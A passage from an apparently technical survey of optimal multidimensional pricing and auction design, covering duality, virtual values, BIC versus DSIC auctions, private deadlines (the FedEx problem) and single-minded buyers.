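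| Number of goods | One price is optimal for c up to |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.57 |

The threshold keeps rising with n and is always greater than (ln n)/3, so it has no upper limit. At the threshold, the best uniform price p satisfies

(n + 1)(c + 1 − p) = c + 1.

This equation compares masses near the top corner, where all values are close to c + 1. Each upper face carries mass c + 1 per unit of area. As this mass moves diagonally inward through the region of buyers, it meets negative interior mass of (n + 1)(c + 1 − p) per unit of area. If there is too little negative mass, some positive mass remains near the corner. It cannot move down the face at no cost, because only movements up or around the mean are costless. If c is below the threshold, any leftover positive mass lies further down the face and can move up at no cost, because the types there do not receive the goods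 whose values rise. Above the threshold, a uniform price does not cater to buyers who value all the goods almost equally, and a lottery appeals to these buyers.

Both comparisons are reversed for additive goods, where bundling requires c to be high enough for the number of goods. With unit demand, having more goods makes it more likely that the buyer's favourite is worth nearly c + 1, so one high price captures most of the surplus. A higher c favours selling to almost everyone, and the seller then earns more by charging for the choice between goods.

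Goods with different distributions can also share one optimal price. If the values are independent and the value of good j has the distribution function x^αⱼ on [0, 1], Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the seller should charge (A + 1)^(−1/A) for every good, where A is the sum of the exponents αⱼ. For two uniform goods this gives 1/√3, as in Kash and Frongillo's example. When the exponents are whole numbers, the uniform case explains the result. A value with distribution function x³ has the same distribution as the highest of three independent uniform values, so a seller who offers one such good and one uniform good is like a seller of four uniform goods who must treat three of them as a single product. Charging one price for all four goods is optimal without that restriction and still possible with it, so it remains optimal. For general exponents, Hashimoto and colleagues solve a dual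 problem that drops convexity, as the relaxed duals for additive goods do.

### Many tastes and a single line of products

Buyers often differ in more ways than products do. Cross-curvature helps little then because, as Abdul Halim and Pass note, the conditions for a concave problem essentially cannot hold when types and products have different dimensions. Bunching is also unavoidable. If types are two-dimensional and products lie on a line, a curve of types typically buys each product. If the seller knew these curves in advance, the problem would reduce to one with a one-dimensional type, but the curves depend on the prices.

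Abdul Halim and Pass look for cases in which the indifference curves are arranged simply. For each product y, they rank buyers by ∂b/∂y, the value a buyer places on a small improvement. X(y) is the set of lowest-ranked buyers whose share of the population equals the share who buy y or something worse. The solution is nested if X(y) expands as y increases. With finitely many products, this means a buyer who declines one upgrade at the posted prices also declines every later one. Then no two indifference curves cross, so no buyer is indifferent among three products.

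Their main results are for types in the unit square and a value of x₁y + x₂F(y), where F is increasing and convex. An improvement at y is then worth x₁ + F′(y)x₂ per unit. In a nested solution, the seller can price each improvement as if it were a separate good. Suppose types are uniform, C(y) is the cost of product y, and the price P′ per unit of improvement lies between F′ and 1. A share 1 − P′ + F′/2 of buyers accepts, and the profit (P′ − C′)(1 − P′ + F′/2) is largest at

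P′(y) = 1/2 + F′(y)/4 + C′(y)/2.

Unlike the square with two quality dimensions, this case involves no differential equation or free boundary. For other densities, the conditions for different products remain independent, so a computer can solve them one at a time. For finitely many products, Abdul Halim and Pass also prove uniqueness under further assumptions, without relying on concavity.

The prices found this way are valid only if the indifference lines do not cross. If they cross, some buyers would want a later upgrade without an earlier one at these prices, which is impossible to buy. Suppose F(y) = Ay² and the cost is (y² + F(y)²)/2. The line for product y meets the top edge of the square at x₁ = P′(y) − F′(y), which must rise with y. Near y = 0 it changes at the rate (1 − 3A)/2, so A cannot exceed 1/3. Abdul Halim and Pass prove that the solution is nested for A below 1/3 when the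 seller offers more than three evenly spaced products. They also show that it is not nested with 20 products at A = 1/2.9, just above 1/3. More generally, they prove that the solution is nested if the cost is sufficiently more convex than F and the slope of F is small enough.

### Utility that is not linear in money

So far, even with a general value b(x, y), we have assumed that each unit of money a buyer pays reduces their utility by one unit. This assumption fails if, for example, buyers must borrow any part of the price that exceeds their cash, at interest rates that are part of their types. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2018), in *The Implementation Duality*, show how much of the theory still holds in such cases.

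Let φ(x, y, p) be the utility of type x from product y at price p, and let ψ(y, x, w) be the price at which this utility equals w. Nöldeke and Samuelson assume that φ falls strictly as the price rises and can take any real value. The two formulas at the start of this section then become

u(x) = max over y of φ(x, y, v(y)) and v(y) = max over x of ψ(y, x, u(x)).

For every type x and product y, utility u(x) is at least φ(x, y, v(y)) exactly when the price v(y) is at least ψ(y, x, u(x)). The map from prices to utilities and the map from utilities to prices therefore form a Galois connection. A utility function is implementable, meaning that some price schedule produces it, exactly when computing prices from it and then utilities from those prices gives the same function back. If φ = b − p, this condition is b-convexity.

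This duality uses only the order of utilities and prices, so results that depend on order still hold. In an earlier version of the paper, Nöldeke and Samuelson use it to derive a sharper form of the principle that a seller can replace any mechanism with a price schedule, and to give a general proof that the seller has an optimal choice. They also show that, under a single-crossing condition, the seller can still implement every increasing assignment of products to types.

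Results that depend on adding utilities do not carry over to preferences that are not linear in money. When utility is linear in money, raising all prices by one unit lowers everyone's utility by one unit and changes nobody's purchase, which is why the seller could set the lowest type's utility to zero. A buyer who borrows at a high rate may respond to the same increase by switching to a cheaper product. The seller also cannot find a buyer's payment by subtracting utility from value. In the linear case, that step turned revenue into an integral against a signed measure and gave the transport problem its objective.

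## Several buyers competing for the goods

A seller who faces one buyer can offer any menu. With several buyers, the menus must be compatible, because a good that one buyer receives is no longer available to the others. Suppose the seller has one unit of a good and faces two buyers whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A price of 1/2 maximizes expected revenue from either buyer alone, but with probability 1/4 both would want the single unit at that price.

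Suppose m buyers draw their types independently from the same density f on [0, 1]ⁿ. A mechanism now maps all the buyers' reports to allocations and payments, and for each good the buyers' probabilities of receiving it must sum to at most 1. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), telling the truth is best for each buyer on average over the rivals' types, provided the rivals are truthful. Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), telling the truth is best whatever the rivals report. Every DSIC mechanism is also BIC, so the best BIC revenue is at least as high as the best DSIC revenue.

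### Which average allocations are feasible

Under BIC, a buyer needs to consider only the average probabilities q(x) of receiving each good after a report of x, and the average payment t(x). These form a one-buyer mechanism, so by Rochet's characterization a convex function u with gradient q describes them. One function is enough for all the buyers. If a mechanism treats them differently, the seller can assign them to its roles at random, which changes neither expected revenue nor the constraints. Expected revenue is then

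m ∫ (∇u(x)·x − u(x)) f(x) dx.

Kolesnikov (2024) points out in *Auctions and mass transportation* that buyers need not risk a loss in any single auction either. The seller can charge a buyer of type x the value of what the buyer actually receives minus u(x). Average payments stay the same, and the buyer's utility is u(x) ≥ 0 whatever the outcome.

It remains to find out which averages q a single supply of goods can produce. Let A be a set of types and F(A) the probability that a given buyer's type lies in it. Good i can go to a buyer with a type in A only if at least one such buyer is present, so

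m ∫_A qᵢ f dx ≤ 1 − (1 − F(A))ᵐ.

In the example with a price of 1/2, let A contain the values above 1/2. The left-hand side would be 1, but the right-hand side is 3/4, so buyers with these values can win with probability at most 3/4 on average.

Kim Border proved in 1991 that such inequalities are also sufficient, and in 2015 Hart and Reny turned them into a single condition. If A is the share s of types with the highest qᵢ, the right-hand side divided by m equals the integral of z^(m−1) from 1 − s to 1. This is the probability that a given buyer has a type in A and wins when the good always goes to the highest-ranked buyer, since a buyer who outranks a share z of types beats all m − 1 rivals with probability z^(m−1). The condition is therefore that the distribution of z^(m−1), with z uniform on [0, 1], convexly dominates the distribution of ∂u/∂xᵢ across types.

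Economists call this a majorization constraint. In *Beckmann's approach to multi-item multi-bidder auctions*, Kolesnikov, Sandomirskiy and colleagues (2022) proved that with several goods it is enough to impose the constraint on each good separately, and used this to show that an optimal auction exists.

With one buyer, z^(m−1) is always 1, so the constraint only requires every slope to be at most 1. The ℓ₁ distance in the transport dual encodes exactly this limit. With more buyers, the slope at one type can be higher if the slopes at other types are lower, so the ℓ₁ distance no longer captures the supply constraint.

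This reduction also requires the buyers to be alike. For two buyers with different distributions and a single good, *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) shows that feasibility is a joint condition on both buyers' average allocations.

### From transport plans to flows

The dual that Kolesnikov and colleagues found uses a transport model that the economist Martin Beckmann published in 1952. A transport plan records where each unit of mass starts and ends, while Beckmann's model records how much mass passes through each place and in which direction. In the bakery example, one load travels right over the first kilometre, one left from kilometre 4 to 1, and two right from kilometre 4 to 6. The cost is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, as before. When cost is a distance, as Fahli and Galichon explain, the plan, the price function and the flow are three equivalent descriptions of one problem.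 But the cost of a flow can also depend on traffic. If a second load on the same stretch costs more than the first, adding up the costs of separate routes no longer gives the total.

In an auction, the cost of congestion comes from scarcity. Imagine that the seller has unlimited supply but must pay a charge Cᵢ(q) for giving a buyer good i with probability q, where Cᵢ is increasing and convex and Cᵢ(0) = 0. By the majorization constraint, any allocation that is feasible in the real auction would cost at most

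Kᵢ = ∫ Cᵢ(z^(m−1)) dz from 0 to 1

per buyer and good. If the seller also receives a fixed refund of K₁ + … + Kₙ per buyer, its best profit in the imaginary problem is at least its best revenue in the real one. The dual problem is to choose the charges that make this upper bound as low as possible.

The imaginary seller has convex costs, like a maker of products whose quality is costly, and the dual of McCann and Zhang for that problem carries over. As before, the unknown function G must satisfy

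∫ (∇u·x − u) f dx ≤ ∫ G·∇u f dx

for every increasing convex u with u(0) = 0. With Cᵢ*(g) again the largest value of gq − Cᵢ(q), revenue per buyer is at most

∫ G·∇u f dx ≤ Σᵢ ∫ (Cᵢ*(Gᵢ) + Cᵢ(∂u/∂xᵢ)) f dx ≤ Σᵢ (∫ Cᵢ*(Gᵢ) f dx + Kᵢ).

Only the second inequality is new, and it follows from limited supply. At an optimum, Gᵢ(x) is again a marginal cost, here the slope of Cᵢ at the probability that type x receives good i.

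The vector f(x)G(x) is the flow through x, and the functions Cᵢ* give its congestion cost. After integration by parts, the constraint on G requires the signed measure of net inflow at each point to convexly dominate the transformed measure μ. Mass flows from lower to higher types, the opposite direction to the movements that incur a transport cost in the one-buyer plan.

With one buyer, the best charge Cᵢ is zero for probabilities up to 1 and infinite above 1. Then Cᵢ*(g) = g for g ≥ 0, so the cost of the flow is its ℓ₁ length, and the dual has the same value as the transport problem of Daskalakis and colleagues.

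With any number of buyers, one can hold G fixed and minimize over the charges first. The slope of the best Cᵢ at z^(m−1) is then the value of Gᵢ at rank z, or zero if that value is negative. The upper bound for all m buyers together becomes the expected sum, over goods, of the highest Gᵢ among the buyers, with negative values counted as zero. So G acts as a virtual value for each good, and the bound is what the seller would get by giving each good to the buyer with the highest virtual value.

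For one good, Kolesnikov and colleagues prove that G is Myerson's ironed virtual value. With two buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1], G(x) = max{0, 2x − 1}. The charge is (q − 1/2)² for q above 1/2 and zero below, so C*(g) = g/2 + g²/4 for g between 0 and 1. The flow cost of 1/6 and the refund of 1/24 add up to 5/24 per buyer, or 5/12 for both. Myerson's auction also earns 5/12. It sells to the buyer with the higher value if that value exceeds 1/2, at a price equal to the rival's value or 1/2, whichever is higher.

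With several goods, Gᵢ may depend on a buyer's values for all of them. The constraint on G must hold for every convex u, so the virtual values already include the ironing.

### Equality and attainment

Kolesnikov and colleagues prove that the best upper bound equals the highest revenue for any number of buyers and goods, if types are independent draws from the same positive density on [0, 1]ⁿ. Optimal charges always exist, but an optimal smooth flow may not, because some of the flow may have to concentrate on the upper boundary of the type space. Kolesnikov and colleagues therefore allow concentrated flows, at a cost of one per unit of mass. The dual optimum is then attained, and the slackness conditions hold with the added condition that a concentrated flow in the direction of good i can lie only on types that receive good i for certain. Concentrated flows are needed even with a single buyer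 and two uniform goods.

A use of the dual is to rule out simple auctions. Suppose there are at least two buyers and two goods, and each buyer's values are independent with continuous positive densities on [0, 1]. If selling the goods in separate Myerson auctions were optimal, each Gᵢ would have to be the ironed virtual value of xᵢ alone. The highest values never need ironing. For a convex u that is positive only near the top corner, such as max{0, x₁ + … + xₙ − s} with s slightly below n, integrating by parts one good at a time gives

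∫ G·∇u f dx = ∫ (∇u·x − nu) f dx.

This is less than ∫ (∇u·x − u) f dx, so G violates its constraint. Each single-good virtual value deducts the buyer's whole rent u, so n of them deduct it n times, but the seller gives up that rent only once. Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu had already shown in 2007 that separate auctions are never optimal here. The proof using G does not carry over to a single buyer, because the slackness conditions then do not determine Gᵢ wherever the buyer gets good i for certain.

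Finding the optimal auction is much harder. In simulations by Kolesnikov and colleagues with two buyers and two goods, all values uniform on [0, 1], the best BIC auction earns 5.7 percent more than separate Myerson auctions. Neither the allocation nor the flow appears to have an elementary formula. The advantage shrinks as the number of buyers grows, since separate auctions then extract almost all the surplus.

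### Finitely many types

*A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) obtains virtual values from a different flow, which runs between types along the incentive constraints. Each buyer has finitely many types, and f(x) is now the probability of type x. The constraint that type x does not gain by reporting y has a multiplier λ(x, y) ≥ 0. The paper treats not participating as one more report, ∅, for which the buyer gets no goods and pays nothing, so the multipliers also cover the participation constraints.

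Now multiply each constraint by its λ and add the results to expected revenue. Payments can be any numbers, so the sum has a finite maximum only if every payment drops out of it. This requires, for every type x,

f(x) + Σ_y λ(y, x) = Σ_y λ(x, y),

where the sum on the right includes y = ∅. The equation describes conservation of a flow. At each type x, mass f(x) enters from outside and joins the mass that arrives from types tempted to report x. All of it leaves towards the reports that tempt x, and it ends at ∅. The terms that remain in the sum are allocations multiplied by virtual values:

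G(x) = x − (1/f(x)) Σ_y λ(y, x)(y − x).

For any flow that obeys conservation, the expected revenue of a Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) mechanism is at most its expected virtual welfare. At the best flow, the two are equal for the optimal mechanism, which gives each good to a buyer with the highest virtual value for it. The seller keeps the good if all buyers' virtual values for it are negative.

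In Hart and Reny's lottery example, the types (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3) are equally likely, and only type (3, 3) is tempted to imitate the others. Half of its mass, 1/6, goes to each of the other two.

| Type | Virtual value of good 1 | Virtual value of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1.5 |
| (0, 2) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

With one buyer, the highest virtual welfare is (0 + 1.5 + 6)/3 = 5/2, which equals the revenue of the menu with the lottery. Type (1, 0) can receive good 1 with probability 1/2 because its virtual value for that good is zero.

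Any flow gives an upper bound on revenue, even if it is not optimal. Cai and colleagues used a simple flow to prove that, when buyers are additive and have independent values, the better of two simple auctions earns at least one eighth of the optimal BIC revenue. One sells each good in a separate Myerson auction, and the other charges each buyer an entry fee and then sells each good to its highest bidder at the second-highest bid. The previous guarantee was one sixty-ninth. Their equality theorem covers only finitely many types, although these can approximate a continuous distribution arbitrarily closely.

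### BIC and DSIC

Under DSIC, every incentive constraint must hold separately for each list of rivals' reports. The dual therefore has a separate flow for each buyer and each such list. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) write out this dual in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* before computing numerical bounds. A buyer's virtual values can change with the rivals' types, while under BIC they depend only on the buyer's own type.

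Zuo (2017), in *Generalizing Virtual Values to Multidimensional Auctions*, compares the linear programs for dominant-strategy (DSIC) and Bayesian (BIC) incentive compatibility. Copying a BIC flow to every profile of rivals' types, and scaling each copy by the probability of that profile, gives a valid DSIC flow with the same revenue bound. The best DSIC and BIC revenues are equal exactly when a flow of this form is also optimal under DSIC.

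The three types above show how equality can fail. The table gives the best revenue for different numbers of buyers.

| Buyers | BIC | DSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.833 | 3.833 |
| 3 | 4.611 | 4.593 |

The flow that splits the mass of (3, 3) equally is optimal under BIC in all three cases. It requires type (3, 3) to gain equally from imitating either of the other types. Under BIC these gains must be equal only on average, but to achieve the same revenue under DSIC they would have to be equal for every list of rivals' types.

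Suppose there are three buyers and both rivals have type (1, 0). A buyer of type (0, 2) then gets good 2 for certain at a price of 2, so type (3, 3) can gain 1 by imitating (0, 2). Type (3, 3) would gain the same amount by imitating (1, 0) if (1, 0) got good 1 with probability 1/2. But when all three buyers have type (1, 0), they cannot each get the good with that probability. The best DSIC auction gives each a probability of 1/3, and the flow that proves it optimal sends all the mass of (3, 3) to (0, 2) when both rivals are (1, 0). A BIC auction can compensate by giving type (1, 0) a better chance when the rivals are not both (1, 0).

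Zuo also argues that if there are at least three buyers and all values are independent and identically distributed, with zero a possible value, the two revenues are equal only if separate sale is optimal. The manuscript is unfinished, and for this part it states without proof a lemma that no virtual value exceeds the buyer's value. The formula for G does not guarantee this by itself, because a good's virtual value is higher than its value if the incoming flow comes mostly from types who value that good less.

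### An optimal auction for two buyers and two goods

For several additive buyers with independent values for several goods, economists long had exact solutions only for special cases such as two-point distributions. In November 2026, Okada and Mikami published the first closed-form solution for independent and identically distributed continuous values. Their solution covers two buyers and two goods, with all four values uniform on [c, c + 1]. It is optimal among all DSIC mechanisms in which truthful buyers never lose money, including those that use lotteries or treat the buyers differently.

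Suppose first that the seller must always sell both goods. The optimal auction compares four outcomes (both goods to buyer 1, both to buyer 2, and the two ways of splitting them). For each outcome, it adds up the winners' reported values for the goods they receive and subtracts a penalty of 1/3 if the goods are split. It then picks the outcome with the highest result. The goods are split when each buyer's value for a different good exceeds the rival's by more than 1/3, which happens in about 10 percent of auctions. Otherwise, the buyer with the higher total value gets both.

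A buyer can get both goods for the rival's total value, or one good for the rival's value of that good plus 1/3. These prices do not depend on the buyer's own report, so truth-telling is always best. The two buyers' choices are compatible because a single comparison of outcomes determines what both get.

For example, suppose c = 7 and the buyers have types (7.9, 7.2) and (7.3, 7.7). Each buyer's value for one good exceeds the other's by more than 1/3, so buyer 1 gets good 1 for 7.63 and buyer 2 gets good 2 for 7.53, which raises 15.17 in total. A second-price auction for the bundle would raise 15.0, and two separate second-price auctions would raise 14.5. If buyer 2 valued good 2 at only 7.4, buyer 1 would get both goods for 14.7, even though buyer 2 would still value good 2 more.

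With a penalty d between 0 and 1, integrating the buyers' utilities against the transformed measure gives a revenue of

2c + 23/30 + (1 − d)⁴/2 − 3(1 − d)⁵/5.

At d = 0 the auction sells each good separately to the highest bidder and earns 2c + 0.667. At d = 1 it always sells the bundle and earns 2c + 0.767. Revenue is highest at d = 1/3, where it is 2c + 637/810, or about 2c + 0.786. Jehiel and colleagues had found this penalty in 2007 by searching within a family of auctions. Okada and Mikami prove that, for every c ≥ 0, no DSIC mechanism that always sells both goods earns more.

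If the seller may keep the goods, the optimal auction for c ≥ 91/15 (about 6.07) adds a reserve price for the bundle, 2c + ε, where

ε = (√(4c² + 6) − 2c)/3.

The reserve is the best price for the bundle when there is only one buyer. The seller keeps both goods if neither buyer's total exceeds the reserve, and otherwise the allocation is the same as before. A buyer who wins the bundle pays the reserve if it is higher than the rival's total. Revenue rises by ε³/12 + 3ε⁵/40. At c = 7 the gain is about 0.00003, and the seller keeps the goods in about one auction in 158,000. But the gain is positive for every such c, so requiring the seller to sell both goods always reduces revenue.

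The proof constructs virtual values c + G(x; y) for a buyer with type x who faces a rival with type y, both measured from the lowest type. For each y, G must satisfy the same inequality as the field of Kolesnikov and colleagues, with equality at the proposed auction. The auction must also give each good to the buyer with the higher virtual value. Where it splits the goods, Okada and Mikami use

G = (3x₁/2 − 1/2, 3x₂/2) for the buyer who gets good 1, and

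G = (3x₁/2, 3x₂/2 − 1/2) for the buyer who gets good 2.

The first of these buyers has the higher virtual value for good 1 exactly when their value for it exceeds the rival's by more than 1/3. Where one buyer gets both goods, both buyers have the same virtual values, so virtual welfare does not depend on who wins.

The proof needs only part of incentive compatibility. When both goods must be sold, it uses the fact that utility is nonnegative and never falls as either value rises. With a reserve, it also uses a condition on types with the same total value: the chance of getting good 1 minus the chance of getting good 2 never falls as the value of good 1 rises. It doesn't use the full convexity of u, so it needs no swept measure. Okada and Mikami also checked the main theorem, including the revenue formula, in the proof assistant Lean 4.

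The threshold of 91/15 comes from the construction of G. A seller who may keep the goods prefers keeping them to selling at a negative virtual value, and the components of G can be as low as about −91/15. A different G might work for smaller c, and Okada and Mikami do not claim the threshold is sharp. For c between 5/4 and 91/15, the same auction remains a candidate. Below 5/4, ε exceeds 1/3 and the reserve affects when the goods are split, so the menu must change. The case of values between 0 and 1 is still open, although Jiang and colleagues' numerical upper bound is within 1.8 percent of the best known DSIC auction.

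It is also unknown whether a BIC auction could earn more than this DSIC auction when c is large. The duality of Kolesnikov and colleagues applies to that question, but nobody has yet found either a BIC auction that earns more or a BIC flow that matches the DSIC auction's revenue.

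## Buyers who know more than their values

So far, a type has been a list of values. Buyers often know other things that the seller would like to know, such as when a parcel must arrive, how many units they can use, or what terms a rival has offered. These facts usually don't enter utility as numbers that multiply a probability. When they don't, the first part of the duality result fails, because one convex function no longer describes the whole mechanism. The primal and dual problems often still have optimal solutions with equal objective values, and a usable certificate of optimality is often still available.

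### Private deadlines

In *The FedEx Problem*, Fiat, Goldner and colleagues (2020) study a carrier whose customers each have a private value v and a private deadline d. Delivery by day d is worth v to the customer, and later delivery is worth nothing.

Suppose half of a carrier's customers need delivery within one day and have values uniform on [0, 1]. The other half can wait two days and have values uniform on [1, 2]. If the carrier could observe deadlines, it would charge 1/2 for one-day delivery and 1 for two-day delivery. It would earn an average of 1/4 from each one-day customer and 1 from each two-day customer, or 0.625 per customer overall.

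With private deadlines, the two-day customers would buy the one-day service for 1/2, and revenue would drop to 0.375. Any one-day price p below 1 limits what two-day customers will pay, so the carrier earns at most

½p(1 − p) + ½p = p − p²/2.

This rises up to p = 1, where it equals 0.5. The carrier therefore forgoes all sales to one-day customers so that it can charge the others 1.

Lotteries cannot improve on this. Let q₁(v) and q₂(v) be the delivery probabilities for the two groups, and u₁(v) and u₂(v) their utilities. Integrating by parts as for a single good, one finds that one-day customers pay at most ∫ (2v − 1) q₁(v) dv on average, with v running from 0 to 1. Two-day customers pay ∫ (2v − 2) q₂(v) dv − u₂(1), with v from 1 to 2. A two-day customer with value 1 can claim a one-day deadline, so u₂(1) is at least u₁(1), which is at least ∫ q₁(v) dv. Each group makes up half the customers,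 so

revenue ≤ ∫ (v − 1) q₁(v) dv + ∫ (v − 1) q₂(v) dv ≤ 0 + 1/2.

The bound equals the revenue, so there is no duality gap. The carrier loses the difference between 0.625 and 0.5 because deadlines are private. The proof uses a single constraint between the two deadlines, at value 1, with weight 1/2.

### One convex function for each deadline

With any number m of deadlines, the carrier can deliver exactly on the reported deadline. Earlier delivery would not please the customer any more, and it could tempt others to copy the report. Nobody overstates a deadline, because late delivery is worthless. The remaining constraints are that each uᵢ is the utility function of a mechanism for one good, and that

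u₁(v) ≤ u₂(v) ≤ … ≤ u_m(v) for every v.

These conditions also deter customers from lying about both their value and their deadline. A customer who understates the deadline is in the same position as a customer who actually has that earlier deadline, and who has no reason to misreport the value.

So m convex functions, linked by an order, replace the single convex function. Together they need not form a convex function of the pair (v, d). For example, if the carrier offers only free two-day delivery, a customer with value v gets utility 0 if the deadline is one day and v if it is two or three days, which is not convex in the deadline.

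One can restore linearity by enlarging the type to list a value for each delivery option, as for general preferences over bundles. Fiat and colleagues point out that the customer is a unit-demand buyer who values the first d of the m options at v and the rest at 0. But these types lie on only m line segments in an m-dimensional space, so their distribution lacks the density that the transformed measure requires.

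### The dual with several deadlines

Fiat and colleagues work with a linear program instead. As with one good, they have multipliers for limited supply and for the requirement that delivery probabilities rise with the value. They add a multiplier αᵢ(v) ≥ 0 for each constraint uᵢ(v) ≤ uᵢ₊₁(v). Let sᵢ be the share of customers with deadline i, let Fᵢ and fᵢ be the distribution function and density of their values, and let Aᵢ(v) be the total of αᵢ above v. Apart from a term for ironing, the virtual value of a customer with value v and deadline i is

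v − (1 − Fᵢ(v))/fᵢ(v) + (Aᵢ₋₁(v) − Aᵢ(v))/(sᵢ fᵢ(v)).

The carrier subtracts Aᵢ because better service for these customers gives those who can wait a day longer a reason to claim the same deadline. It adds Aᵢ₋₁ because better service also makes these customers less eager to claim an earlier deadline. In the example, A₁ = 1/2 lowers the virtual value of one-day customers from 2v − 1 to 2v − 2, which is never positive.

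This dual can also be written as a transport problem. Each deadline has its own line of values, and all the lines meet at value 0. Each line carries the transformed measure of its group, scaled by the group's share. Mass moves along a line under the same rules as for one good. Positive mass on line i may also jump, at zero transport cost, to the same value on line i + 1, where utility is at least as high.

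| Place | Mass in the example |
|---|---|
| common point, value 0 | +1 |
| one-day line, between 0 and 1 | −1, spread evenly |
| one-day line, value 1 | +1/2 |
| two-day line, value 1 | −1/2 |
| two-day line, between 1 and 2 | −1, spread evenly |
| two-day line, value 2 | +1 |

The unit of mass at 0 moves up the one-day line and cancels the mass there at zero transport cost. The half unit at the top of that line moves across and cancels the −1/2. The unit at value 2 moves down an average distance of 1/2, so the total transport cost is 1/2, which equals the revenue.

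For continuous values on a bounded range, Fiat and colleagues solve the problem for every joint distribution of values and deadlines. They work backward from the longest deadline. Let Rᵢ(p) be the average revenue from a customer with deadline i at price p, and let Tᵢ(p) be the best total revenue from customers with deadline i or longer when i-day delivery costs p. For the longest deadline, T_m = s_m R_m. For the others,

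Tᵢ(p) = sᵢRᵢ(p) + T̂ᵢ₊₁(min{p, rᵢ₊₁}),

where T̂ᵢ₊₁ is the lowest concave function that lies on or above Tᵢ₊₁, and rᵢ₊₁ is the price at which Tᵢ₊₁ peaks. If p is above rᵢ₊₁, it does not constrain the later options. Otherwise, it limits the average price of (i + 1)-day delivery. The best price for one-day delivery is the one that maximizes T₁.

The multipliers also follow from these curves, since αᵢ(v) is the rate at which the slope of T̂ᵢ₊₁ falls at v, up to the peak. In the example, the slope of T̂₂ drops from 1/2 to 0 at a price of 1, which gives the weight of 1/2 used above. Only the first part of the duality result therefore fails to carry over. The primal and dual optimal values are still equal, both optima exist, and the certificate has an explicit formula. No such formula is known for two additive goods.

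### Lotteries and the size of the menu

Replacing Tᵢ₊₁ with T̂ᵢ₊₁ means randomizing the price. Suppose the two groups are again equally large, all one-day customers have value 2, and two-day customers have value 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the carrier charges 2 for one-day delivery, it cannot charge two-day customers more than 2. A price of either 1 or 2 earns an average of 1 per two-day customer, whereas a price of 4 would earn 2.

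A random price of 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3 also averages 2, but earns 4/3. The equivalent menu offers a two-thirds chance of two-day delivery for 2/3, or certain two-day delivery for 2. A customer with value 4 gets a utility of 2 from either option and from one-day delivery, so the menu is incentive compatible. Revenue per customer rises from 3/2 to 5/3.

Each price for i-day delivery can split in this way into two prices for (i+1)-day delivery, so the i-day service may need 2^(i−1) options. A menu with m deadlines may then need 2^m − 1 options in total, or 1,023 for ten deadlines. *The menu complexity of "one-and-a-half-dimensional" mechanism design* (Saxena, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2017) constructs cases for every m in which the optimal mechanism needs this many.

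Coming close to the optimum takes far fewer options. Saxena and colleagues showed that some menu with on the order of m²/ε options always earns at least a share 1 − ε of the best revenue. Limiting the menu amounts to approximating the concave revenue curves with connected straight segments, and a moderate number of segments fits them well. In some cases, though, they found that keeping the loss to order 1/m² still requires on the order of m² options.

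If each revenue curve v(1 − Fᵢ(v)) is concave, a condition known as declining marginal revenue, the carrier needs no lottery and posts one price per deadline, though some of these prices may be equal. Uniform distributions satisfy this condition. Real price lists can violate the incentive constraints. FedEx once quoted one of the paper's coauthors a higher price for a later delivery, and she bought the earlier one by misreporting her deadline.

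Declining marginal revenue also helps when buyers have private limits on the quantity they can use. *Optimal Multi-Unit Mechanisms with Private Demands* (Devanur, Haghpanah and Psomas, 2017) studies a buyer who values each of the first d units at v and any further units at zero, where both v and d are private. Under this condition, the best mechanism sets a price for each number of units and uses no lotteries. Revenue is a concave function of these prices, so a computer can find the best ones quickly.

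### If the seller knows nothing about deadlines

The carrier may have good data on values but no idea how deadlines relate to them. It then lacks a distribution of the whole type from which to compute a transformed measure. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, assume that such a designer maximizes the worst-case payoff over all joint distributions that fit the known part, and ask when the designer should ignore the unknown part.

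For deadlines, the carrier gets the best guarantee by selling only one-day delivery at a single price. At price p it earns p(1 − F(p)) whatever the deadlines are, where F is the distribution of values among all customers. In the worst case, where everyone has a one-day deadline, no mechanism earns more than the best such price. In the first example, values across both groups are uniform on [0, 2], so the guarantee is 0.5. That carrier would gain nothing from learning how deadlines and values are related.

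Zhang and Zhou prove a general version for designers whose payoff does not depend directly on the unknown part. The best mechanism that ignores the unknown part is optimal if one worst-case type can stand for the incentives of all types that share the same known part. This holds if those types are all most tempted by the same lie and their utility functions form a convex set. If they are tempted by different lies, the designer can sometimes gain by screening them. The proof still uses duality to obtain the worst-case distribution.

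### Buyers who want one particular package

Deadlines have an order because earlier delivery is at least as good as later delivery for everyone. The customers of an internet provider that also sells television and telephone service can't be ordered this way. Some want only internet, some want internet with television, and some want internet with telephone. Either larger package satisfies the first group, but neither satisfies the customers who want the other.

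*Optimal Mechanism Design for Single-Minded Agents* (Devanur, Goldner and colleagues, 2020) studies buyers of this kind, who have a private value v for one package and get nothing from anything that does not contain it. As with deadlines, each package has its own convex utility function. If A and B are the two larger packages and C is internet access alone, then u_C must be at least as large as both u_A and u_B, and each constraint has its own multiplier.

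If marginal revenue is declining, posted prices remain optimal for any set of packages. Otherwise, the recursion for deadlines works only if each package has at most one immediate superior. If A and B are both immediately above C, the recursion fails because only the cheaper of A and B limits the price of C. The seller therefore cannot tell whether A's price limits C's without knowing B's price.

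In an example that Devanur, Goldner and colleagues constructed, the best posted prices earn 3.155 and the best menu earns 3.2. Their allocation rule implies these prices:

| Chance of getting the package | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/7 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4/7 | 0.86 | – | 0.86 |
| 5/7 | – | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 6/7 | 2.57 | – | 2.57 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.86 |

Customers who want only internet access can do no better than the best offer from the other two menus. The menu with that offer changes at values of 2, 5, 7 and 9, where u_A and u_B are equal and the multipliers on both constraints are positive. Between these values, ironing keeps each delivery probability constant over long stretches, and the stretches for A and B overlap. For u_A and u_B to meet again, the lower one must become steeper, so each meeting requires a new delivery probability.

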